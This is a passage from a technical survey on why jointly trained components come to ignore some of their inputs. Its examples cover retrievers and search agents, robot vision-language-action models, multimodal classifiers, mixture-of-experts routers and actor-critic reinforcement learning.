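An untrained retriever returns documents unrelated to the input. A reader that trains on them learns to ignore them, so the retriever stops receiving a useful gradient before it has learned to find better ones. Guu and colleagues call this a vicious cycle.

The cycle can also start when the retriever returns the same documents for every input, as in the story-writing experiments of Lewis and colleagues. The reader can store anything generally useful from those documents in its own weights, and after that, reading them again doesn't improve its output.

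Lewis and colleagues called this retrieval collapse. They suggested that stories may require less factual knowledge than questions do, and that long outputs may give the retriever less informative gradients.

Another of their experiments makes the second cause plausible. They asked their system for a quiz question whose answer was Hemingway, and calculated how strongly each output token (a word or piece of a word) pointed to a particular document. One document stood out at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but the preference faded after the title's first token. BART, the same generator without retrieval, could also complete the title from its first two words. If most tokens in a long story are as predictable from earlier ones, few of them can help train the retriever.

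A jointly trained model can learn to use what it retrieves. Lewis and colleagues asked their trained system who held each of 82 political offices that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the right year, it named about 70% of the office-holders correctly. With the other year's copy, it was right for 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the documents directly tests whether the system's answers depend on them, and here it changed most of the answers.

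Guu and colleagues took several precautions against the vicious cycle. Before joint training, they trained the retriever to find the document that a given sentence came from, so that it returned related documents from the start. They hid names and dates more than ordinary words, because a reader can often guess an ordinary word from the rest of the sentence. They also removed the document that contained the original sentence. Otherwise the reader could copy the missing word from it, and the retriever would learn to look for exact matches.

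A warm start helps the components find a better solution when one exists, but it can't make documents useful for a task that doesn't require them. Lewis and colleagues started their main experiments with a retriever that already knew how to find passages containing answers. If the story-writing system had the same start, that did not prevent its collapse.

### When the model already knows the answer

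Many later systems use a fixed search engine, which can't collapse during training. The language model can still learn to ignore the results.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Context-Parametric Inversion* during instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example requests and responses. They gave the model passages that contradicted the knowledge stored in its parameters and counted how often it gave the passage's answer. A passage that agreed with that knowledge would not have shown which source the model used.

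Llama2-7B followed the passages about 30% of the time before instruction tuning. The rate rose to 60% early in tuning and then fell to around 35%, while the average score on standard benchmarks kept rising. The same rise and fall appeared in two other model families and on three instruction datasets. It also appeared when the instruction was to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The drop remained when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test, so the model was not just memorising those facts. It also remained when every training example came with a context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on the user's text, and proposes that models therefore learn to give that text less weight. But the rarity of such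 examples can't be the whole cause if the drop also occurs when they are common.

Goyal and colleagues favour an explanation based on the order in which a model learns. If a passage mentions that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, a model needs the passage to name Emmy's instrument, but if the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, the loss is higher on examples like Emmy's, so they dominate the gradient and the model learns to use the passage. After that, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on memory. The robot model that ignored its instructions also trained on scenes where it did not need them.

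Goyal and colleagues derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context rose and fell as the theory predicts, though they don't claim that this caused the change in behaviour.

Training on a specialist subject can have a similar effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChipLingo*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents about chip-design software and tested it with and without retrieved documents. The percentages are accuracies on the company's own benchmark, with another language model as the judge:

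| Training so far | No documents | Correct documents | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on chip design | 24.5% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Chip-design documents | 48.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| Plus questions and answers | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Plus examples with retrieved documents | 59.7% | 64.8% | 57.4% |

Correct documents raised the original model's accuracy by 7.3 points, but they lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points once it had been trained on chip-design documents. The retrieved text still affected the trained model, since ignoring it would have left accuracy unchanged. Before training, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with correct documents than with irrelevant ones, but afterwards it was 0.3 points lower, so the text seems to have distracted the trained model rather than informed it.

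Instruction tuning may also make a model more sceptical of unsupported claims without making it ignore documents. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models from three families before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models were much more likely to reject an unsupported false statement, but when the falsehood came in a coherent passage with evidence, both versions followed it 88 to 100% of the time. A model that scores low on a test with unsupported contradictions may therefore still follow a full document. Scepticism probably doesn't explain all of Goyal and colleagues' results, though, because they saw the decline with coherent fictional passages too.

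### Search agents and rare successes

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. In a common method called GRPO, the agent makes a group of attempts at each question. Training then makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. As with the retriever's gradient, a group provides no training signal if all its attempts earn the same reward.

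Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how this training affects the balance between prior knowledge and new evidence. They built a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock has changed in 5% of cases, an ideal player would put the chance of a changed lock at 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice, so the hammer is the better choice only after the second failure.

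Small language models learned from games in which the player switched tools with these probabilities. Reinforcement learning then moved the models towards the better choice, raising the probability of the hammer from 56% to 77% after two failures and lowering it from 22% to 10% after one.

But when the original games rarely showed the switch, with the hammer appearing in 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of using it by between a quarter and a half. Learning depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run expected to have about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. When the 1-in-232 models received four or eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

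These models had at most 85 million parameters and did no retrieval, so the figure of 35 may not apply to search agents. But search agents have the same underlying problem, because a reward can't strengthen a way of using evidence that the agent almost never tries.

Some search agents search less, or less widely, as they train. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) retrained several earlier designs with a limit of 32 turns per question. In two of them, AutoRefine and ReSeek, the number of different queries and the share of relevant documents found stayed flat or fell during training. AutoRefine ended up searching less than once per question on average.

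Lee and colleagues blame this failure on the text these agents write to reflect on each search, which lengthens the context and makes training less stable. AutoRefine, one of these agents, averaged 0.260 on ten benchmarks, while Search-R1, a simpler agent, averaged 0.342. During training, Lee and colleagues had their own agent review its finished attempts and rewarded it for correcting them. Its queries became more varied as training went on, and it averaged 0.429.

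Other agents stop answering. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes agents trained with a reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Missing and wrong answers both earned zero, and the agents answered less and less often. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed about the same. Small penalties for skipping a search or an answer prevented the collapse. An agent can also keep producing text that no longer depends on the question. According to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), earlier research traced some training failures to outputs that had turned into a fixed template.

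### Answering when the evidence is missing

A search agent can search normally and still answer when it has found no evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this by deleting every passage that supported the answers to a set of questions from the agent's copy of Wikipedia. The instructions allowed the agent to abstain. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

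This result shows that the agents were insensitive to missing evidence and didn't tend to withhold an answer when the search results didn't support one. They did search, and they used what they found. Search-R1, which learned from the same kind of reward, made 2.49 searches per question on the intact corpus. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim, between 58% and 73% of previously correct answers changed to the false one, depending on the agent.

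This happened because every training question had an answer, and the reward was 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 for anything else, including abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

The original model was also probably less sensitive to evidence than its starting rate of 47% suggests. Every model that Yang and colleagues compared abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact. Much of the abstention that training removed may therefore have been a general tendency not to answer.

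### When a model relies too much on retrieval

The opposite failure is a reader that abstains although it knows the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages, and to reply that there was not enough information if they didn't contain the answer. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 trials. It was right 83.7% of the time with no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, and 77.6% of the time with the passages its retriever normally found.

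The test was small, with 37 different questions about well-known subjects, and the model abstained because of the instruction, not because of anything in training. A user who wants every answer to rest on a source may prefer abstention, but it is a failure for someone who just wants the most accurate answer.

Agents can also search when they don't need to. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained an agent with a reward for correct answers and found that by step 50 it searched on almost every question. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent needs to search.

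The share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose during training, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A fixed penalty on searching led the agent to skip searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250.

Tang and colleagues instead compared attempts with and without search for each question. They penalised all searches on questions the agent could reliably answer without them. On questions that needed searching, they penalised only searches beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt. These penalties began after accuracy had stopped improving and applied only to correct answers. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1.

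### Training remedies

One remedy is to train on counterfactual contexts, passages altered to contradict what the model knows. Memory then gives the wrong answer, so the model can reduce its loss only by using the passage. Goyal and colleagues found that this helped mainly on tasks similar to the altered examples. A model that learned to answer questions from altered passages did not necessarily learn to follow an instruction to change a famous quotation.

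*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a more targeted method, and reports that a simple classifier can often detect from a model's internal state whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory. The method marks the conflicting statements and trains the model to attend to them. On single-step questions with altered contexts, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 49.0% to 91.7%. On SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, the score rose from 46.0% to 53.3%.

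Greater reliance on context reduces accuracy when the context is bad. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares Qwen3 models fine-tuned with different amounts of context in health, economics, law and psychology. Training with more context improved accuracy when the test included supporting passages, but generally reduced it when the passages were missing or misleading.

The last training stage of *ChipLingo* included correct, irrelevant and incomplete sets of documents to teach the model when to use what it retrieves. Afterwards, correct documents raised accuracy by 5.1 points compared with having no documents, while irrelevant ones still lowered it by 2.3 points. The gap between the two was back to 7.4 points.

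For search agents, Yang and colleagues varied the whole corpus. In some versions they rewrote the key passage so that the correct answer changed, and in others they deleted it so that the correct response was to abstain. They gave 1 for a correct answer backed by evidence, 0 for an unnecessary abstention, and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has that evidence and a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and at λ = 0 it should always guess.

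Standard GRPO can cancel this penalty because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In a group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever λ is. With λ at 0.1, standard GRPO made agents abstain on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the division. They also began with worked examples of careful searching, since the original agents rarely searched past the repeated false claims. After the full training, eight copies of a false claim overturned 29 to 31% of correct answers.

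Another approach is to train the searching component directly. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a team in which a leader assigns searches, searchers write reports, and an answerer uses the reports that the leader selects. If the searchers learned only from the final answer, a good report would go unrewarded whenever the leader or answerer failed to use it. Sun and colleagues therefore first trained a simpler system with one searcher and one answerer, then used it as a teacher that scored every token the new searchers wrote. This let the searchers learn even from questions that the team always got wrong. The team averaged 38.7% on seven question sets, while a similar team trained on a language model's ratings of the searchers' reports averaged 34.6%.

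## Why do some inputs and expert modules crowd out others?

A system that receives several inputs, or contains many similar modules, can come to rely on only a few of them. One cause is overlap between inputs, as when a language model's weights already contain the information in a retrieved document. Another is that learning to use one input first removes much of the error that would have trained the system to use the others. An early lead matters even more when the system also chooses which of its modules to train, because it then selects and trains the leading module more often.

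### When the image gives away the instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. It learns by imitating demonstrations. People often record the demonstrations by repeating one task many times in one scene, so the image alone reveals the task.

*LangForce* gives a limit on how much the instruction can then matter. Let v be the image, l the instruction and a the action. The conditional mutual information I(l;a|v) measures how much the action reveals about the instruction to someone who has already seen the image:

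I(l;a|v) = H(l|v) − H(l|a,v).

Here H(l|v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction given the image, and H(l|a,v) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action too. The second term can't be negative, so

I(l;a|v) ≤ H(l|v).

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(l;a|v) also equals H(a|v) − H(a|l,v). If the training loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, this difference is how much the lowest possible average loss rises when the model ignores the instruction.

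Suppose that 95% of scenes admit only one instruction and 5% admit two equally likely ones. The uncertainty is 1 bit in the ambiguous scenes and 0 elsewhere, so H(l|v) = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits. Ignoring the instruction therefore loses at most 0.05 bits of information per decision. A policy that ignored it could still do the right task in 97.5% of scenes, because a guess would be right in half of the ambiguous ones. The loss is probably smaller later in a task, because once the arm has started moving towards the bowl, the image shows which object is the target.

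*LangForce* tested this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks, by training the same model with and without instructions:

| Task set | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task. In Goal, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, H(l|v), is up to log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits at the start of a task. A policy without the instruction can only guess among the ten tasks, and its 9.8% success rate is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

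The bound limits what a policy gains by using the instruction, but it doesn't determine whether the policy uses it. *LangForce* goes further and argues that when the image determines the instruction, a model can't learn to depend on the instruction at all. But a policy could read the task from the instruction and ignore the same clues in the image without increasing its training loss.

Tests on trained models suggest that both things happen. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gave the VLA OpenVLA-OFT instructions translated into nine languages. On Goal, success fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%. On Object, French and Spanish made almost no difference, but Arabic reduced success from 98.4% to 73.2%. On Spatial, success fell from 97.6% to between 49.2% and 64.0%, even though *LangForce*'s model had learned those tasks well with no instructions. The instruction can therefore be redundant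 in the data and still affect what the robot does. The drop doesn't prove that the model understood the English version, because unfamiliar text alone may disrupt a network.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that with blank instructions, the same model's success hardly changed on Object and dropped significantly only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the results on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task.

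*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) attributes the neglect of language to a different imbalance. A demonstration has hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction, so a model sees far more variety in images than in language. This may slow the learning of language, but it can't be enough to cause the neglect, because demonstrations in Goal also have one instruction each and models trained on them follow it.

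### Conflicting images

A conflict between two inputs shows which one dominates. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image, with 100 cases per condition. The arm moved towards the instructed side 98% of the time with the matching image, 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene, and only 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, which is worse than the 50% expected from a random choice.

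They also tested the model with no image, and it moved the right way 63% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because the model had never trained without images. The test with opposing images gives better evidence that the image overrode the instruction, because the model had trained on images of that kind.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. It reports that current vision-language-action models often repeat the behaviour they learned for a scene, regardless of the instruction. The same models score above 90% on the original tasks, so those scores give almost no indication that the models ignore instructions in this way.

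### When the instruction overrides the image

The image is not always the dominant input. In one example from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), it is unclear whether the image was dominant. A researcher replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and asked for the salad dressing, and the robot picked up the soup. The robot might have recognised the scene and repeated its usual movement, or it might have associated the words "salad dressing" with a place on the table.

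*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. The researchers tested six VLAs on tasks from the Object set and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models went almost exclusively to where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

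They then kept the same scene but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place that the scene's original task required, so they were following the scene. The three π-family models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though the object was now somewhere else. For these models, the instruction determined the destination but overrode what the camera showed.

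The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. It can go to the parts of the network that process the image, which then pass on the location of the named object, and it can also go directly to the parts that produce actions. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It never reached the object when they blocked the route through the image, but it did in 64 trials when they blocked the direct route.

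π0.5 was therefore locating the moved object and using the result, but the direct route usually outweighed it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route still left 199 successful reaches out of 200, so the route was nearly redundant there. In π0, an older model, blocking either route produced no reaches to moved objects. That model seems to have lost much of its ability to locate objects by name. The two models make the same mistake for different reasons, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

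Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) that points to the same conclusion. Replacing π0.5's internal representation of one task with that of a second made the arm go to the second task's object.

### Making the neglected input matter

One remedy, from *When Vision Overrides Language*, compares a model's predicted movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. This makes things worse if the instruction causes the error. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0.5, the arm reached a moved can of soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. Most of the first grasps landed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

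Their method strengthens the instruction's effect through the image and subtracts its direct effect. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% with moved objects from the Object set, but fell slightly on the original tasks, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method can only amplify an ability the model still has. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name hardly affected where π0.5's attention went.

*LangForce* adds a training objective that rewards a model when its action reveals more about the instruction than the image does. This raised average success on a benchmark of unfamiliar-looking scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%. But for an ideal model, the average reward equals the conditional mutual information, which can't exceed H(l|v). If each scene in the data has only one instruction, H(l|v) is zero, so there is no reward to gain. The improvement presumably comes from scenes with some ambiguity, or from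 the model's imperfect guesses about the instruction.

Changing the data avoids the bound. Lin and colleagues cut demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each movement in words and trained a model to produce the movements without images. The instruction is then no longer redundant, because there is no image to predict it from. Pretraining on a mixture of these segments and ordinary demonstrations raised success on real robots to 83.3%, 45 points higher than for a model without such pretraining. Pretraining on the segments alone also beat pretraining on ordinary demonstrations, so the benefit did not come only from more training.

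### When one input gets a head start

Other inputs can crowd out an input even if it carries information that none of them provides. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple classifier with two inputs, or modalities, such as a picture and a caption.

In their model, each of K classes has a characteristic pattern in each input. Each pattern is usually strong enough to identify the class by itself, but with a small probability (μ₁ for the first input and μ₂ for the second) it is too weak. Each input has its own one-layer encoder, and the classifier adds the encoders' outputs. Training uses gradient descent, starting from small random weights.

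A network trained on one input fits the training data perfectly, with a test error close to μ₁ for the first input or μ₂ for the second. A joint network could do better by using one input to make up for weakness in the other, but usually only one encoder learns the pattern for each class. The joint network also fits its training data perfectly, but its test error is about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the average chances that each input's encoder is the one that learns a class's pattern. If μ₁ is 2%, μ₂ is 6% and p₁ is 70%, the joint error is about 3.2%, compared with about 2% for the first input alone.

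The proof depends on how fast an encoder's response to a pattern grows. Near zero, the network's activation function is a power of at least 3, so a neuron that responds weakly gets a very small gradient. In the simplest case, a response of strength g grows at the rate g². If the two encoders start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 by the time the first reaches 1, so an 11% lead has grown to a factor of 12. The network can then classify most training examples with the first encoder, so the loss falls and the second gets little further training. As with the lagging encoder of a variational autoencoder, a small difference early in training decides whether the network learns to use the encoder.

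The result depends on several of these assumptions. If each encoder's response grew only in proportion to its current strength, the initial ratio between them would stay the same. Encoders that have already trained separately start with strong responses, so neither has to fall behind. Huang and colleagues also prove that a losing encoder's own test error is at least 1/K, which they call almost random guessing. This guarantee is weaker than that description suggests, because random guessing would have an error of 1 − 1/K, while failing on a single class would be enough to produce an error of 1/K.

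*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The argument assumes that a model learns features in order of how well they predict the label and stops when it makes no training errors. If training on images alone takes ten features and training on sound alone takes eight, joint training learns at most eight in total, because it can pick the most predictive features from both inputs and so eliminates its training errors sooner. Two separate models would learn eighteen between them, and the additional features can help on new examples.

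The theorem allows for cases where joint training does better than separate training, because some features exist only in the combination of inputs and separate models can't learn them. Du and colleagues found that, on some classes of video, a joint model's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two separate models' accuracies.

To measure what each encoder had learned, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its output. The table also includes OGM-GE, a method that reduces the gradient of whichever input is ahead:

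| Data and encoder | Joint training | Joint with OGM-GE | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, images | 15.6% | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 43.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| UCF101, images | 75.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| UCF101, motion between frames | 48.1% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Every encoder learned less in joint training, and in each dataset one lost much more than the other. OGM-GE recovered much of the loss for motion but none of it for the images in VGG-Sound. Du and colleagues recommend training the encoders separately. If combinations of inputs don't matter, one can then average the encoders' predictions. Otherwise, one can train a joint model whose encoders also learn to reproduce the outputs of the separately trained ones.

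### Do balancing methods deliver balance?

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) compared OGM-GE and several similar methods with plain joint training on two standard datasets, where the task was to judge a speaker's sentiment from text, voice and video. Averaged over five runs, the methods changed accuracy by between −7.6 and +1.2 points, and none was reliably better than plain training. Their effects also depended on the optimiser.

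Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong thing. A low training loss may mean that an input is informative, or that the model has memorised it or found a misleading cue. In one artificial test, the input the model learned faster was also useful on new data, and OGM-GE reduced test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In another, the input learned faster was useful only during training. OGM-GE correctly suppressed it, but test accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

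Training losses also don't show when inputs are useful only together. Kaffeza and colleagues built a task in which a hidden bit determined which of two inputs carried the answer. Each input held one further bit, and the hidden bit was the XOR of the two. Accuracy was close to 50% with either input alone and 88% with plain joint training, but it fell to 76% with OGM, the basic version of the method. Both inputs had a training loss of about 0.69 nats, the same as for a coin flip, so the losses gave OGM no information about the value of combining them.

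They also estimate how much accuracy a system loses by giving each input the same weight in every example. On one dataset, the best fixed weights gave 79.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% when they chose the weights separately for each example. The 88.6% is an upper limit that a real system is unlikely to reach, because they used the correct answers to choose the weights.

These experiments used small networks and one kind of task, so balancing may work better elsewhere. But equal use of inputs is a doubtful goal anyway. Text is more informative than video about sentiment in these datasets, so a good model should rely on it more.

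### How a router comes to favour a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. This lets a model have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Designers intend the experts to learn different things, but the router can end up sending most tokens to the same few experts.

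*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses a simplified model whose output is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. Each expert's training update is proportional to its probability. Suppose two experts both output 0, the target is 1, and the router gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After one small update, their outputs might be 0.06 and 0.04. The first is now closer to the target, so the router's next update raises its probability. That expert then gets a larger share of the following update, and its lead grows. The effect is stronger in a real model, where only a few experts are selected for each token and the others learn nothing from it.

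An expert that falls far behind recovers slowly, even if it would now be the better choice. When its probability p is small, the gradient on its score is proportional to p, and so is the effect of a change in score on p. With two experts, p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)²Δ, where Δ is the expert's advantage. Recovery takes roughly 1/(2pΔ), so an expert starting at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one starting at 1%.

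Recovery can be faster with more experts. If the most heavily used competitor does worse than the other competitors, the router shifts probability away from it, and some of that probability goes to the neglected expert. Under favourable conditions, the recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

Xu, Deng and Zeng also prove that in a version with one target for all inputs, no expert's probability ever reaches zero. As the output approaches the target, the error vanishes and the router stops changing before it excludes any expert completely. This result has limited practical value because the final probability can be tiny and training may end long before an expert recovers.

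The researchers tested recovery in a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer. They pushed one expert's average probability down to between 0.5% and 4%, then measured whether it returned to 5% within 1,024 training steps. In some runs, they removed the difference between this expert's router gradient and a leading competitor's on the type of text the expert had handled most. Recovery then took 840 steps on average, instead of 796. Distinctive text therefore helped the expert return, but most of the recovery didn't depend on this signal. The expert had been in regular use before they suppressed it, so the result may not apply to one that never learned anything useful.

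### Equal load and useful specialisation

The standard defence is a load-balancing loss, which models such as GShard and Switch Transformer add to the main loss. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give it as

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token goes to one of two experts and both are equally busy, L = 2(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If one expert gets everything, L = 2. The gradient on Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so the penalty pushes hardest against the busiest expert.

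This penalty can conflict with the main loss when one expert is better for a token. A 2024 method instead adds a bias to each expert's score before the router selects experts. After each batch, it adjusts each bias by a small fixed amount, down if the expert received more tokens than average and up if it received fewer. This avoids adding a balancing gradient that could interfere with learning.

Neither method ensures that the experts learn different things. Suppose a model trains on equal amounts of Korean and Arabic text and sends each token to one of two experts:

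| Routing | Load-balancing loss | Share of an expert's tokens in its main language |
|---|---|---|
| Each language has its own expert | 1 | 100% |
| A coin flip for every token | 1 | 50% |
| 90% of both languages to one expert | 1.64 | 50% |

The load-balancing loss can be equally low whether experts specialise or the router assigns tokens at random. It also doesn't measure how certain the router is about each token, since the router can send individual tokens to one expert with near certainty while the total load stays even.

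In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) used a real version of this example, with Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. They trained 98 small models with different balancing methods and settings. The choice of method mattered little, and much less than the number of text sequences over which they balanced the load. A sequence is usually in one language, so balancing within each sequence forces Korean text, for example, onto every expert. Balancing over many sequences lets each language have its own experts while keeping all the experts in use. Models whose experts were both specialised and evenly used also predicted text better, and the pattern held in a model 35 times larger.

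Complete specialisation was not ideal either. Falke and colleagues built a router that assigned tokens to experts by language. It performed best when it assigned only the most distinctive tokens this way, about half of the total, and learned where to send the rest. When it assigned every token by language, including digits and punctuation, it did worse than routers that had learned all their assignments.

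Experts can also differ in quality even when their loads are equal. Teng and colleagues kept the usual load-balancing loss but gave more weight in training to experts whose tokens had a high loss. In models with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%. When they sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the loss increased by 4.3% less than with standard training. The bias-based method scored 64.3%, but they report just one setting for it at this size. Falke and colleagues found it about as good as the other methods when all of them balanced over the same amount of text.

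## When does a critic dominate the actor it trains?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Many systems divide the agent into an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The two train together, but people usually discard the critic afterwards and run only the actor. So the critic can't take over the finished system's work, whereas one of two cooperating language-model agents can. Here, a critic dominates an actor when the actor's behaviour comes to reflect the critic's needs or errors more than the task.

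The return G is the total reward from some point onwards. The critic's output V(s) is an estimate of the return from state s, the agent's current situation, if the actor carries on as it does now. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. In its simplest form, it is

A = G − V(s).

If the critic predicts a return V(s) of 6 and the actual return G is 10, the advantage A is +4. Training moves the actor's weights in the direction A ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the actor gives to action a in state s, so actions with positive advantages become more likely. The critic learns by reducing the squared error (V(s) − G)².

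In this form the critic supplies only a baseline. Because V(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it reduces noise but leaves the actor's average gradient unchanged. Many methods give the critic more influence through bootstrapping, which replaces some of the later rewards with the critic's own prediction:

A = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. An error in V(s′) can now make a bad action look good.

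### One network, two losses

Actors and critics often share most of their layers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a shared network needs a single loss that combines the policy and value terms. These terms can differ greatly in scale.

Suppose returns are near 100, the critic starts by predicting 0, and the value loss is half the squared error. The gradient on the critic's output is then about −100. If the training code scales advantages to about 1, and the actor gives the chosen action a probability of 0.5, the gradient on that action's logit (the score that the network converts into a probability) is −A(1 − π) = −0.5, where A is the advantage and π is the probability. If the two outputs have weights of similar size, the layers shared by the actor and critic receive a signal from the critic about 200 times as strong as the actor's. These layers then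 learn features that predict returns, whether or not those features help choose actions.

The imbalance shrinks as the critic improves. Dividing the returns by 100 reduces the critic's initial gradient to −1, and the PopArt method handles scales that change during training.

Separate actor and critic networks can still compete if one limit applies to the size of their combined update. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) used such a limit in some experiments. If the critic's gradient is 100 times as large as the actor's, the actor gets only about 1% of the permitted update.

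Rescaling also can't help if the actor and critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, where accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but the critic's prediction depends on how many parts remain. If the shared features hold only what the critic needs, the actor can't tell which parts are defective, and its best policy is to reject everything.

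Garcin and colleagues measured this difference in 16 video games using PPO, an actor-critic algorithm meant to limit how far each round of updates moves the actor's probabilities. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which game level the agent was in than shared features did, and the actor's carried 20% less. Such information can help an actor memorise the training levels instead of learning a general policy. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

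Sharing can still be useful. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that it helped prevent collapse in two Atari games with frequent rewards but made collapse worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Because the games differ in other ways, the paper also tested one of the first two with 90% of its rewards hidden, and sharing became harmful there too. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) offers a compromise by training the actor and critic in separate phases while still letting the actor learn features from value prediction.

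### Actions the critic overrates

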